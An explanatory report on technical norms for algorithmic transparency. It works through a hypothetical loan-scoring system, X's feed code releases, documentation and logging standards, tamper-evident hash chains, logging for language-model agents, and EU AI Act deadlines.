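# Technical norms for transparency: engineering records, explanation techniques and the choice of what to audit

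## What does it mean for an algorithmic system to be transparent?

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, regulate or are affected by decision-making software should be able to find out what it does and why. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when computers began to score consumers for credit. It now covers software that ranks job applicants, orders social media feeds, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, or writes text.

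An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, decides or generates, together with its data, its settings, its interface and the people who act on its output. The definition is this broad because someone who studies only the program will miss a good part of how harm arises. In a 2023 survey, *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig trace harm to wrong decisions by the software, to the way people use it (for example, when nobody may overrule it or staff cannot interpret its output), and to combinations of the two.

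Technical norms are rules, set by standards, laws or accepted practice, for how engineers should build, document, explain and test algorithmic systems. Where no norm applies, outsiders depend on whatever the company happened to keep and chooses to show.

### The parts of a loan-scoring system

A hypothetical lender uses software to score each applicant and approves a loan only if the score is 600 or more. Applicants see little beyond the decision, but the system behind it has nine parts.

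| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Business goal | Sets what the lender wants from the system, such as profitable lending with few losses |
| Target variable | Gives the model something measurable to predict: default within a year |
| Training data | Supplies the records of past borrowers from which the model learns |
| Features | Describe each applicant in the input variables that the model uses, such as income |
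| Model | Turns the features into a score |
| Threshold | Turns the score into a decision, at 600 |
| Refusal letter | Gives a rejected applicant the reasons |
| Human review | Lets a member of staff reconsider a case and overrule the software |
| Log | Keeps a time-ordered record of what the running system did |

A system's goal is easy to confuse with its target variable. A lender, for example, wants to make money on loans, but its model predicts whether a borrower will default within a year. A borrower who stops paying in the fourteenth month is therefore recorded as a success in the training data, even though the lender loses money on the loan. Someone also has to decide how many missed payments count as a default.

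In their survey, Hauer and colleagues describe the same gap in a system that Austria tried out to predict which job seekers would stay unemployed. The company that built it said the goal was to spend less on further education and get more people into work, but the software was measured by how many of its predictions were correct. Even "in work" had to be defined by how soon someone found a job and how many days it lasted. Hauer and colleagues call these choices operationalisation, and they doubt that any complex notion has one version that everybody accepts.

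The threshold also needs separate attention, because the same model, trained on the same data, refuses more people when the threshold is higher. A description of the model alone therefore leaves out the score an applicant needs to be accepted.

### Transparency, explanation and auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes between transparency, explanation and auditability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, operation and use. An explanation is an understandable account of why the system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. A system is auditable if it can be independently checked against stated criteria, and an audit is that check, done systematically and with a record.

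A company can publish a system's code without enabling outsiders to audit the system or users to learn why it made a particular decision. In January 2026 the social network X published code for its "For You" feed, which picks and orders posts for each user. Readers could learn from the code, for instance, that the software filtered out posts more than a day old. But researchers told Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that they lacked the trained model, any account of its training data, and the weightings of likes, replies and other reactions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the release created a false impression that outsiders could use it for auditing. Users also could not work out from the release why a particular post had appeared.

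An explanation can likewise be useful without access to the code. In August 2026 X began testing a tool called Under the Hood. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, it gives users who posted at least ten times in the past month a file showing how the ranking system affected their account and posts. The file summarises labels that may have limited how many people saw the posts. X released more of its code at the same time, but the file would be just as useful to its recipient without it. The file does not let outsiders check whether X applied the labels correctly or consistently across users.

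COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is the usual example of a system that can be audited without being open. Its vendor kept the formula secret, and courts did not explain individual scores in any depth. Journalists at ProPublica still compared scores with what defendants went on to do and found systematic racial bias, as Verma and colleagues recount. The vendor disputed the analysis, and a long argument followed about which measure of fairness was right. That argument could rest on evidence because outsiders had scores and outcomes to test.

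Transparency and auditability overlap more than their definitions suggest. Verma and colleagues count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions of auditability, all of which are information about the system. The two differ mostly in who receives that information. If a lender opened its records to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement and published nothing, its system would be auditable but still opaque to every applicant.

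The definition also requires independence. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit. Internal audit departments have some distance from the product, but outsiders tend not to trust their findings, partly because companies seldom share them.

### Disclosing information and answering questions

Hauer and colleagues start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability. An actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, which is whoever is entitled to hold it to account. The forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A lender cannot have this exchange with every applicant and every regulator, particularly if it updates its software often. Hauer and colleagues therefore look for ways to spread the exchange over time, which they sort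 into two kinds.

A transparency mechanism discloses information about how people developed or use a system. For example, a lender might publish its definition of default so that readers can decide whether it measures something sensible. An inspectability mechanism lets a third party query the system or its data and judge the answers. The lender might let a tester submit made-up applications and see the scores, so that the tester can find out whether the lender's claims about its model are true.

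The survey follows a system through eight phases, here with the lender's version of each:

- A. Requirements engineering: the lender fixes its goal and the circumstances in which staff will use the system.
- B. Data collection: someone gathers records of past loans and decides how to measure default.
- C. Construction of the training set: staff label the records, choose features, and repair or delete faulty entries.
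- D. Choice of method: engineers select a learning procedure and its settings.
- E. Training: they divide the records between training and testing, and run the procedure.
- F. Quality assessment: they count the model's errors on records it has not yet processed.
- G. Use in an application: the lender makes rules for its staff, including when they may overrule a score and how an applicant can object.
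- H. Evaluation in use: the lender checks whether the working system serves the goal set in phase A.

Across these phases the authors find fifteen things to disclose but only three kinds of inspection. A third party may examine the data, feed the system any input and see the output, or study the system's outputs in live operation. They know of no inspection mechanism for phase A. An outsider can read the lender's statement of its goal and disagree with it, but has nothing to test.

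Their rough cost estimates are low for nearly every disclosure, medium for access to data, and high for both kinds of access to outputs. Access to outputs is rated high because the operator must protect the people in the records and because a determined tester could copy the model or learn to game it. The low estimates cover only publication. If nobody recorded how the lender collected its data, it is often impossible to reconstruct this later, which is a reason to keep records at the time.

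The authors also consider access to outputs the most valuable way to judge whether a system suits its purpose, and think that disclosure alone allows only very limited judgements. This gives a company an obvious temptation to publish a good deal cheaply and let nobody test the system.

Some of the drawbacks of disclosure may also be less serious than companies suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* analyzes an earlier code release, from 2023, when X was still called Twitter. It accepts that people may use such information to promote their own posts, but points out that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. X left its weightings out of the January 2026 release "for security reasons" and published them seven months later.

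### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

People who call for transparency often ask for the source code. Hauer and colleagues regard this as a misunderstanding. They start from the fact that a system that learns has two bodies of code. The training code computes a statistical model from data, and the scoring code contains the finished model and applies it to new cases. At the lender, engineers run the training code when they build or update the model, while the scoring code runs whenever somebody applies for a loan.

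Neither the training code nor the scoring code is enough for a reader to understand the system. The model that the training code produces also depends on the past loans, the parameter settings, the rule for when to stop training and, with some methods, the order of the records. Engineers usually keep the settings and the measures of quality and fairness outside the code. The scoring code is more useful, since anyone who has it can score invented applicants, but it doesn't show which past borrowers the model learned from or how the lender counted errors. The figure of 600 may also be stored in a separate settings file.

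X's releases show how much more a reader can learn from each addition. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from New York University's CSMaP, argued that readers could learn little from the 2023 release without the model's features, parameters and data. The version of 13 August 2026 included much more. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, describes training code, synthetic data for experiments, and the ranking formula's actual coefficients: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by copied link, and −234 for a report of abuse.

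Readers promptly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. They were wrong, and X's developers added a note the next day to explain why. The formula does not count likes and reports. For each viewer, the model predicts the probability *p* of every possible reaction, and the software multiplies each probability by its coefficient *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

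On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. Suppose a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117, less than half as much. The published numbers were correct, but people misread them because one sentence of documentation was missing.

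To use the formula, a reader also needs the probabilities, which come from the trained model. According to *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the release, X did not publish the live model's trained values, and it replaced several cut-offs in the filtering rules with a dummy number. X has released a small, frozen copy of the model, but the live one is larger and keeps learning from new data. A reader therefore knows how X combines its predictions but cannot compute the score that a given post received. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check whether X runs the code it published.

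A tester can examine a model without seeing its code. To find out whether the lender's model penalises age, the tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's age from 23 to 65, and compare the scores. There are also questions that code review cannot answer. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Reading the model's coefficients could not establish this, because the finding concerns the gap between what people are shown and what they want.

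Publishing code can still be useful. Hauer and colleagues themselves suggest publishing the short script that cleans the training data, as the easiest way to disclose what the engineers deleted and filled in. Code is enough in this case because the script contains everything that needs to be disclosed.

### Who needs to find out what

The description "transparent" is incomplete without an audience, and five audiences recur. Hauer and colleagues largely leave it to the law to decide which forum may see what, and note that experts can handle raw material that the general public would need in prepared form.

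The user works with the system or reads its output. At the lender, the user is the loan officer, who needs to know what a score means, how often it is wrong, which applicants it is least reliable for, and whether staff may overrule it.

The affected person is the one the output is about, here the loan applicant. An applicant who is refused wants the reason, a chance to check the facts behind it, an idea of what would have changed the result, and a way to object. The developers of the Austrian system asked for much of this. They wanted job seekers to be able to see and correct their data and to contest the output, which was meant only to support a human decision.

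The provider develops and supplies a system, and the deployer uses it. A lender that built its own model is both. A lender that bought its model has to find out whether it suits its own customers, so it needs to know the conditions the provider intended it for. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that admits fifty employees to a well-lit office. In most cases, the police could not use the same system to search for suspects in a public space.

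The auditor has to establish whether claims about the system are true, so descriptions are not enough. Diakopoulos holds that an auditor must at least be able to submit inputs and observe outputs, and some audits need much more access. He adds that an audit provides information but does not by itself hold anyone to account. Another body, such as a regulator, court or campaign group, has to act on the findings.

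The public has the least use for technical detail. Its main interest is in the system's goal, including what the lender or the state is trying to achieve, who bears the errors, and whether the system should exist at all. Publishing a goal takes little effort, but the operator may then have to defend the system. After activists and researchers called the Austrian software discriminatory, its operator had to defend it in repeated public discussions.

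## What should engineers record while they build and run a system?

Engineers should record enough for someone else to find out later why they designed the system as they did and what it did in a given case. During development, they should write down the reasons for their choices and keep track of data, versions and tests. Once the system is running, they should keep a log. Most of these records take little effort if engineers make them at the time.

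### Records from development

A development record should begin with the goal and the reason for choosing the target variable. The lender might write that it wants profitable loans, that it predicts default within a year because it has twelve months of payments for nearly all past borrowers, and that this target misses people who stop paying later. The record should also list the options the lender rejected. For example, a two-year target would have caught the borrower who stopped paying in the fourteenth month, but it would have excluded the most recent loans. These notes let a reader tell a deliberate compromise from an oversight. They take perhaps an afternoon to write, but managers may still resist them because a written record of a weakness prevents managers from later claiming that nobody noticed it.

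For each dataset, engineers should record who collected the data, when, from whom and with what permission, who labelled it and under what instructions, and which records staff deleted or repaired. This provenance record helps an outsider find out whether the people in the data resemble the people the system will judge. The people in the lender's training data do not quite resemble its applicants, because the lender knows the outcome only of loans it granted, so the data contains nobody it turned away. An auditor who reads this will want to check how the model scores applicants similar to those the lender rejected.

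Labelling records show how clearly default was defined. If two staff members label the same 200 accounts and disagree about 30 of them, the instructions are vague and probably cause some of the model's errors. Double labelling takes staff time, and data from a broker may come with no history.

A version history lists every change to code, data and settings, with its date, author and reason. An outsider can use it to establish what was running on a particular day. Most engineers already use software that tracks code, but settings are easier to forget. If a manager at the lender raised the threshold for one weekend, the extra refusals could be explained only with a versioned settings file. Keeping a full copy of every training set takes up space and keeps personal information in existence for longer. Storing the data once and recording each addition and deletion takes less space and still lets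 engineers rebuild any earlier state.

Engineers should record test results with the exact versions of the model and the test data, break errors down by group, and include the runs that went badly. Outsiders can then see how often the model is wrong and for whom. If a team tries forty models on one test set and reports only the best, that model's score is partly luck, and readers who know about the other thirty-nine can discount it. Storing results costs almost nothing, though repeating the tests for each new version takes computing time.

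When the model is finished, engineers can hash and sign its file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different string. To sign the file, the provider combines its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A lender that buys a model can check this way that it received the file the provider tested. Signing takes seconds, but the provider has to guard the secret key, because a thief could use it to sign other files as the provider.

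A bill of materials lists what went into the model, including datasets, software libraries and any earlier model the engineers built on, each with its version and hash. If someone finds a fault in a dataset two years later, the list shows which models used that dataset. Software can mostly keep the list up to date, except where a supplier will not disclose what its own product contains. Neither a signature nor a bill of materials is evidence of quality or proof that the signed model is the one making decisions.

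### Datasheets, model cards and ISO/IEC 12792

Outsiders can use these records more easily if every company arranges them the same way. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is unsuitable for. At about the same time, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people, and its limits.

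A formal standard now covers the same topics in more detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 12792 in November 2025. The standard, *Information technology* (2025), sorts information about an AI system into four levels. The context level deals with workers, consumers and the environment, and the other three describe the system, its models and its datasets.

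| Level | Main information elements | Examples from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| System | Governance, risk and quality management; intended purposes, capabilities and limitations; recommended and precluded uses; inputs and outputs; components; logging; human factors; configuration; testing, measurements in operation and comparison with alternatives | Suitable for personal loans but not mortgages; when staff may overrule a score; results against loan officers working without the software |
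| Model | Processing performed; dependence on other models; fit with the system's purposes; features; algorithm; how engineers built it; settings for training; hardware and computing cost; data used; correctness | Predicts default within a year; uses income and existing debt; error rates by age group |
| Dataset | Provenance; properties; domain and purposes; biases and limitations; societal considerations; preparation; maintenance | Loans granted in certain years; no refused applicants; how staff filled in missing incomes |

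The target variable has no heading of its own. The closest heading is the model's coherence with the system's intended purposes, where the lender could explain why it predicts default within a year. But a company could easily write only that the model supports lending decisions, without explaining the choice of target.

The standard also allows for systems that contain parts made by other companies. A lender that builds on a general-purpose model can write its own account of the whole system, refer to the supplier's document for the model, and add a section on anything it trained itself. It can leave out the supplier's advice on uses unrelated to loans.

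ISO/IEC 12792 is a vocabulary, and each organisation decides how much of it to use. The standard gives examples of information that may be inappropriate to disclose, such as proprietary source code, or the pay of data labellers where publishing it would invade their privacy. It also allows an organisation to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each element. These exceptions are reasonable, but they let a company that would be embarrassed by a disclosure decide whether to make it. The standard's headings are most useful to an outsider as a checklist for spotting what a company has left out.

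### How much companies disclose

Companies leave a lot out, and the most detailed evidence of this concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good disclosure. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Twelve of those concern how the company acquired its data. For instance, it has to name its five main sources for each method of acquisition. The rest of the 100 cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

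The team asked companies to submit reports about themselves. For six of the 13, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, it gathered the information itself. AI agents helped with the search, and team members checked every item the agents found.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. However, some companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

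Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the models' effects on the economy. They published many test results, but often with too little detail to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. This omission is serious because a model can do well on questions that were in its training data, just as the lender's model could do well on the borrowers it was trained on without predicting accurately for new ones.

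Companies that release their main model for others to download don't always document it well either. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The three highest-scoring companies overall sell mainly to businesses, and they may score well because business customers ask for documents before they buy. Wan and colleagues themselves attribute most of the variation to how much priority a company gives to transparency.

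The index counts only what companies have published, so its scores are better evidence about transparency than about auditability. Even a company with 95 points may have published inaccurate information.

### What a running system should log

An outsider needs the log to see what the system did with a particular applicant, because development records cannot show this. Standards bodies are drafting two related standards for logging. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, covers logging in AI systems of every kind. The draft European standard EN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), supports the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says the work was deliberately divided so that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European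 one ties it to the law.

Neither standard appears to be final yet. By June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment on 28 May. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July fact sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists both as under development. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, offers only the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 for sale. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip its formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so objections to a draft may not change the first published version.

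Both drafts start from events. CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and includes an expected change that does not happen. At the lender, this would cover a credit report that never arrives, or a human review that nobody carries out by its deadline. The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 sorts the triggers for logging into three groups:

- Operation: the system logs software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The lender would log each application and decision, as well as an income of 300,000 where the applicant probably meant 30,000.
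- Automated monitoring: monitoring software detects an attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the range the system was meant for, or drift (a gradual change in how the model behaves or in the data it receives). The lender might log an alert that approvals of applicants under 25 have dropped by a third in a month.
- Human oversight: a person intervenes or inspects. The lender would log each occasion on which a loan officer overruled a score.

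The provider selects which events to log according to risk and has to justify the selection in its technical documentation. The documentation should also explain how accurate the timestamps are, how privacy and storage limit what is logged, and what the system does when the log runs out of memory. An auditor may find this documentation as valuable as the log itself, because it is the only place to learn what the engineers decided not to record. The drafters accept that nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use, so the selection needs regular review.

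An entry may contain a timestamp, the component that produced it, an event-type code, a severity level, and the data. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft also requires error details: what failed, whether the system tried again, what it fell back on, and whether it notified the user. It calls for user identities only where privacy permits.

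VDE reports that organisations should keep long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes, and should back these up securely. Written rules specify who may read, add or delete entries. Outsiders may have access if they have permission and can guarantee to keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

CEN requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace its cause. This is a better rule than a fixed number of days, because a pattern of discrimination at the lender may become visible only after thousands of decisions. If the lender deleted its logs every 90 days, it might destroy the evidence before anyone had reason to look for it.

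### One refused loan, field by field

Suppose the lender's software refuses an application on 12 March 2026. A useful log entry could look like this:

| Field | Recorded value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 | Exposes a gap if somebody removes an entry |
| Timestamp | 2026-03-12T10:42:07Z | Fixes the time and the order of events |
| Source | scoring-service-2 | Identifies the component that made the entry |
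| Event code | loan-decision | Allows an auditor to pull out every decision |
| Severity | routine | Separates ordinary decisions from alarms |
| Case | 7F31, a pseudonym | Links the entry to the letter and any review |
| Inputs | income 28,400; existing debt 11,900; months in job 7; and the other features | Preserves what the model received |
| Credit report | stored copy 5512, with its hash | Preserves the source of some of those inputs |
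| Versions | code 8.4; model 3.2; settings 17, each with its hash | Identifies the software that made the decision |
| Output | 583.2 | Gives the score before any decision |
| Threshold | 600 | Explains how the score became a refusal |
| Decision | refuse | Records the result |
| Reasons sent | high debt for income; short time in job | Allows comparison between the letter and the model |
| Previous hash and own hash | two strings of characters | Make later changes detectable |

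If a loan officer reconsiders the case and approves the loan, the lender should add a new entry with the same case number and keep the old one unchanged. Otherwise nobody could tell how often people overrule the software.

To replay the decision, an auditor takes the stored code, model and settings, checks their hashes against the entry, and loads them with the same software libraries that the lender used in March. The auditor then feeds in the logged inputs and compares the new score with 583.2. The inputs have to be the ones the model received at the time, because by the summer the applicant may have changed jobs and the credit agency may have corrected its report. A score from the newer records would not show whether the original score can be reproduced.

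Library versions matter because they can round numbers slightly differently. The difference is usually harmless, but if the threshold is 600 and one version gives an applicant 599.9998 while another gives 600.0001, the lender would refuse the applicant using the first version and accept them using the second. The lender should therefore record how it rounds scores before comparing them with the threshold.

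A match shows that the recorded parts are enough to produce the recorded decision, but the inputs may still be false and the decision unfair. A mismatch can be more informative because it means the log omits something that affected the result or contains an error. Once the replay works, the auditor can also change one input, such as the months in the job, and run it again.

CEN requires less than exact replay. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system was operating as the version the provider put on the market, and within its intended purpose. An entry without the individual inputs might meet that requirement, but it would do little to help an applicant find out whether the lender had used the wrong income.

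### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. ISO/IEC 24970 lists checks against tampering among the tasks of logging, and a common way to provide them is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(entry i, h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value that everybody knows.

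If someone at the lender changes the score in entry 48213 from 583.2 to 538.2 to make the refusal look less marginal, an auditor who recomputes that entry's hash will get a different result from the stored one. The person could replace the stored hash too, but the old hash was used to calculate the hash of entry 48214, which would then no longer match. They would have to replace that hash as well, and every later one to the end of the log. They could avoid this by finding a different text for entry 48213 with the same hash as the original, but good hash functions make that infeasible in practice.

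An insider who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. An outside body therefore needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the lender sends one every evening, nobody can rewrite the entries before that point without producing a chain that doesn't match the outside copy. Someone could still alter entries made since the last copy was sent. They could also delete the last twenty entries before the next copy is sent, and the shorter chain would pass every check.

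A chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether an event was left out. To detect missing events, an auditor needs a count from another source. If the credit agency billed the lender for 1,204 reports in a week and the log contains 1,180 decisions, the auditor knows to ask about the other 24, and the lender has to account for them. Some applicants may have withdrawn.

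### Language models and agents

The loan model turns a short list of numbers into a score, but a language model's output depends on all the text it receives. That text can include standing instructions from the company that runs the model, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has looked up. The log has to contain this text or point to a stored copy. If it contains only the user's question, a reader cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the company's instructions or a faulty document.

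Engineers should record more for an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. If the lender uses an agent to check payslips, the log should give the name of the tool, the exact request, the result, and the permission under which the agent acted for each action, or tool call. Engineers should log the result because the agent bases its next step on it, and a web page or database may return something different the next day.

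Agents can also pass work to other agents. If the payslip agent starts one sub-agent for each document, log entries from dozens of sub-agents will arrive mixed together. Each entry therefore needs its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it, so that a reader can rebuild the tree of tasks and find which sub-agent misread the payslip and what the main agent did with the mistake. The ISO/IEC draft lists handoffs between AI systems as a source of log data.

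Replay is harder, because a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and usually draws each one at random according to its calculated probabilities. Engineers can log the starting number, or seed, for the random draws, or make the model always take the most probable token. Even then two runs may differ, because computers round when they add, so a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) equals 0, since the 1 is lost in rounding. A busy server may group its calculations differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

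If a system might not produce the same output again, the log has to store the output itself. When auditors rerun an agent, they should give it the recorded tool results instead of letting it use the tools again, because it might send an applicant the same email twice. This works until the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time, because the log has no result for that call.

Auditors can also run the same input many times and count how often the error recurs. If the payslip agent repeats the error in 30 runs out of 100, the logged failure was typical. If it never does, the error is rare or depends on something missing from the log. A hundred clean runs are limited evidence, since an agent that makes the error 3 percent of the time would still produce them about one time in twenty.

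### Privacy, cost and volume

The most serious objection to detailed logs is privacy. A complete record of refused loans, for example, contains financial details about the people the lender turned down. ISO/IEC 24970 allows organisations to limit what they log and how long they keep it, and to remove identifying details, if they explain the limits.

Deleting someone's data from a hash-chained log would break the chain. The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and putting only a hash of it in the log. Anyone could work out an income from a plain hash by hashing every plausible income until one matched, so the lender should add a long random string to the data before hashing it, store the string with the data, and delete both together.

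After the deletion, nobody can replay the decision. Removing identifying details also limits audits, since an auditor who does not know applicants' ages cannot check whether the lender refuses more young people. Deciding how long to keep full entries therefore means weighing the privacy of everyone in the log against the chance of proving harm to some of them.

Logging also costs money, and ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that it adds complexity and can slow a system down. Storing a scoring system's log entries costs very little. If the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and each entry takes two kilobytes, a year's entries take 730 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Engineers' time and the stored copies of credit reports will cost more.

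The objection is stronger for agents. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, and the model receives an average of 50,000 tokens of text, or about 200 kilobytes, at each step. Saving every request in full then takes 40 megabytes per task, or 400 gigabytes a day if the agent completes 10,000 tasks a day. But most of this is repetition, because each request contains the earlier ones. If the text grows steadily from almost nothing to 100,000 tokens, saving only the new text at each step takes about 400 kilobytes per task, a hundredth as much.

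Companies may not need to send logged data in real time. An early proposal for the European logging standard, published by the British standards body BSI, mentions a "blackbox" approach, in which the system stores its data and people retrieve it only when they need it. This is cheaper, but it doesn't help anyone who has to stop a failure while it is happening.

An auditor can check a log too large to read in full by filtering it by event code and severity, then drawing a random sample from the entries that remain. Recording less to save space is riskier. A lender might log only refusals because those are the decisions people complain about. An auditor could then replay every refusal and still not know whether applicants with the same income and debts had been approved.

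## Which standards and laws require transparency, and are they followed?

Few laws require a company to keep all the records its engineers should make, but a growing number require some of them. Lenders in the EU and the United States must give many refused applicants an explanation, and some employers and AI developers must commission audits. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, will not apply to lenders until December 2027. Studies of rules already in force suggest that many organisations ignore them or decide they are exempt.

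### How a technical standard acquires legal force

A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow the resulting standard, but a company that does gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirement unless they can show otherwise.

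For example, Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it leaves most of the detail open. A standard that fills in the detail acquires legal force in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and its sister body for electrical engineering, CENELEC, to write the standard.
2. Their joint committee on AI produces a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. This stage is the enquiry.
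3. CEN and CENELEC publish the final text. As Smith explains, an annex matches its clauses to the parts of the Act they are meant to satisfy.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Companies that follow the cited standard gain the presumption for the requirements it covers.

Publishing a standard is therefore not enough to create the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the standard after publication, and until the citation appears, a lender that follows every clause has only a good argument that it complies. The lender may also ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in some other way. In either case, it assesses its own loan-scoring system before using it, because among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can need an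 outside certifier. The presumption would matter most if an authority investigated later.

CEN is writing the EN 18229 series to give companies this route for transparency. An early project page from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, but CEN has since separated them.

| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
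| 1 | Logging | In enquiry since 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published on 7 August 2026; enquiry ran until 7 October |

None of the three gives a presumption of conformity yet. CEN warns readers not to call the draft of Part 1 a European Standard. If the committee keeps to its planned date, the Commission will have about six months to review and cite Part 1 before lenders have to comply with Article 12. A related quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead, and Portail Qualité lists it as published in 2026.

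Both the standards and the process of drafting them are hard for outsiders to examine. The German standards body sells the CEN draft on human oversight from 105.20 euros. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that two campaign groups were entitled to free access to four toy safety standards. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has pressed the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more open.

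### What the AI Act requires, and when

The lender's software is high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Four of the Act's articles concern transparency most directly.

| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers build high-risk systems that automatically log events relevant to risks, major changes and monitoring | 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
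| 13 | Providers give deployers instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and how to interpret the output | Same dates as Article 12 |
| 50 | Providers tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on generated content; deployers disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026; providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks |
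| 86 | Deployers explain the system's role in a seriously adverse decision and the main elements of that decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

These dates reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as lending and by a year for regulated products. The legislators said they did this mainly because the standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities to supervise the rules. The amendment left most of Article 50 unchanged. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on that article and that companies can follow a voluntary code on marking generated content.

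The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, so it did not postpone Article 86, which is in a later chapter. But Article 86 concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. So an applicant who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would probably fail.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender launches its software in November 2027 and makes only small updates, it could avoid Articles 12, 13 and 86 for years. Lenders and regulators will probably argue about whether retraining the model on new loans counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the amendment sets no such deadline for private lenders.

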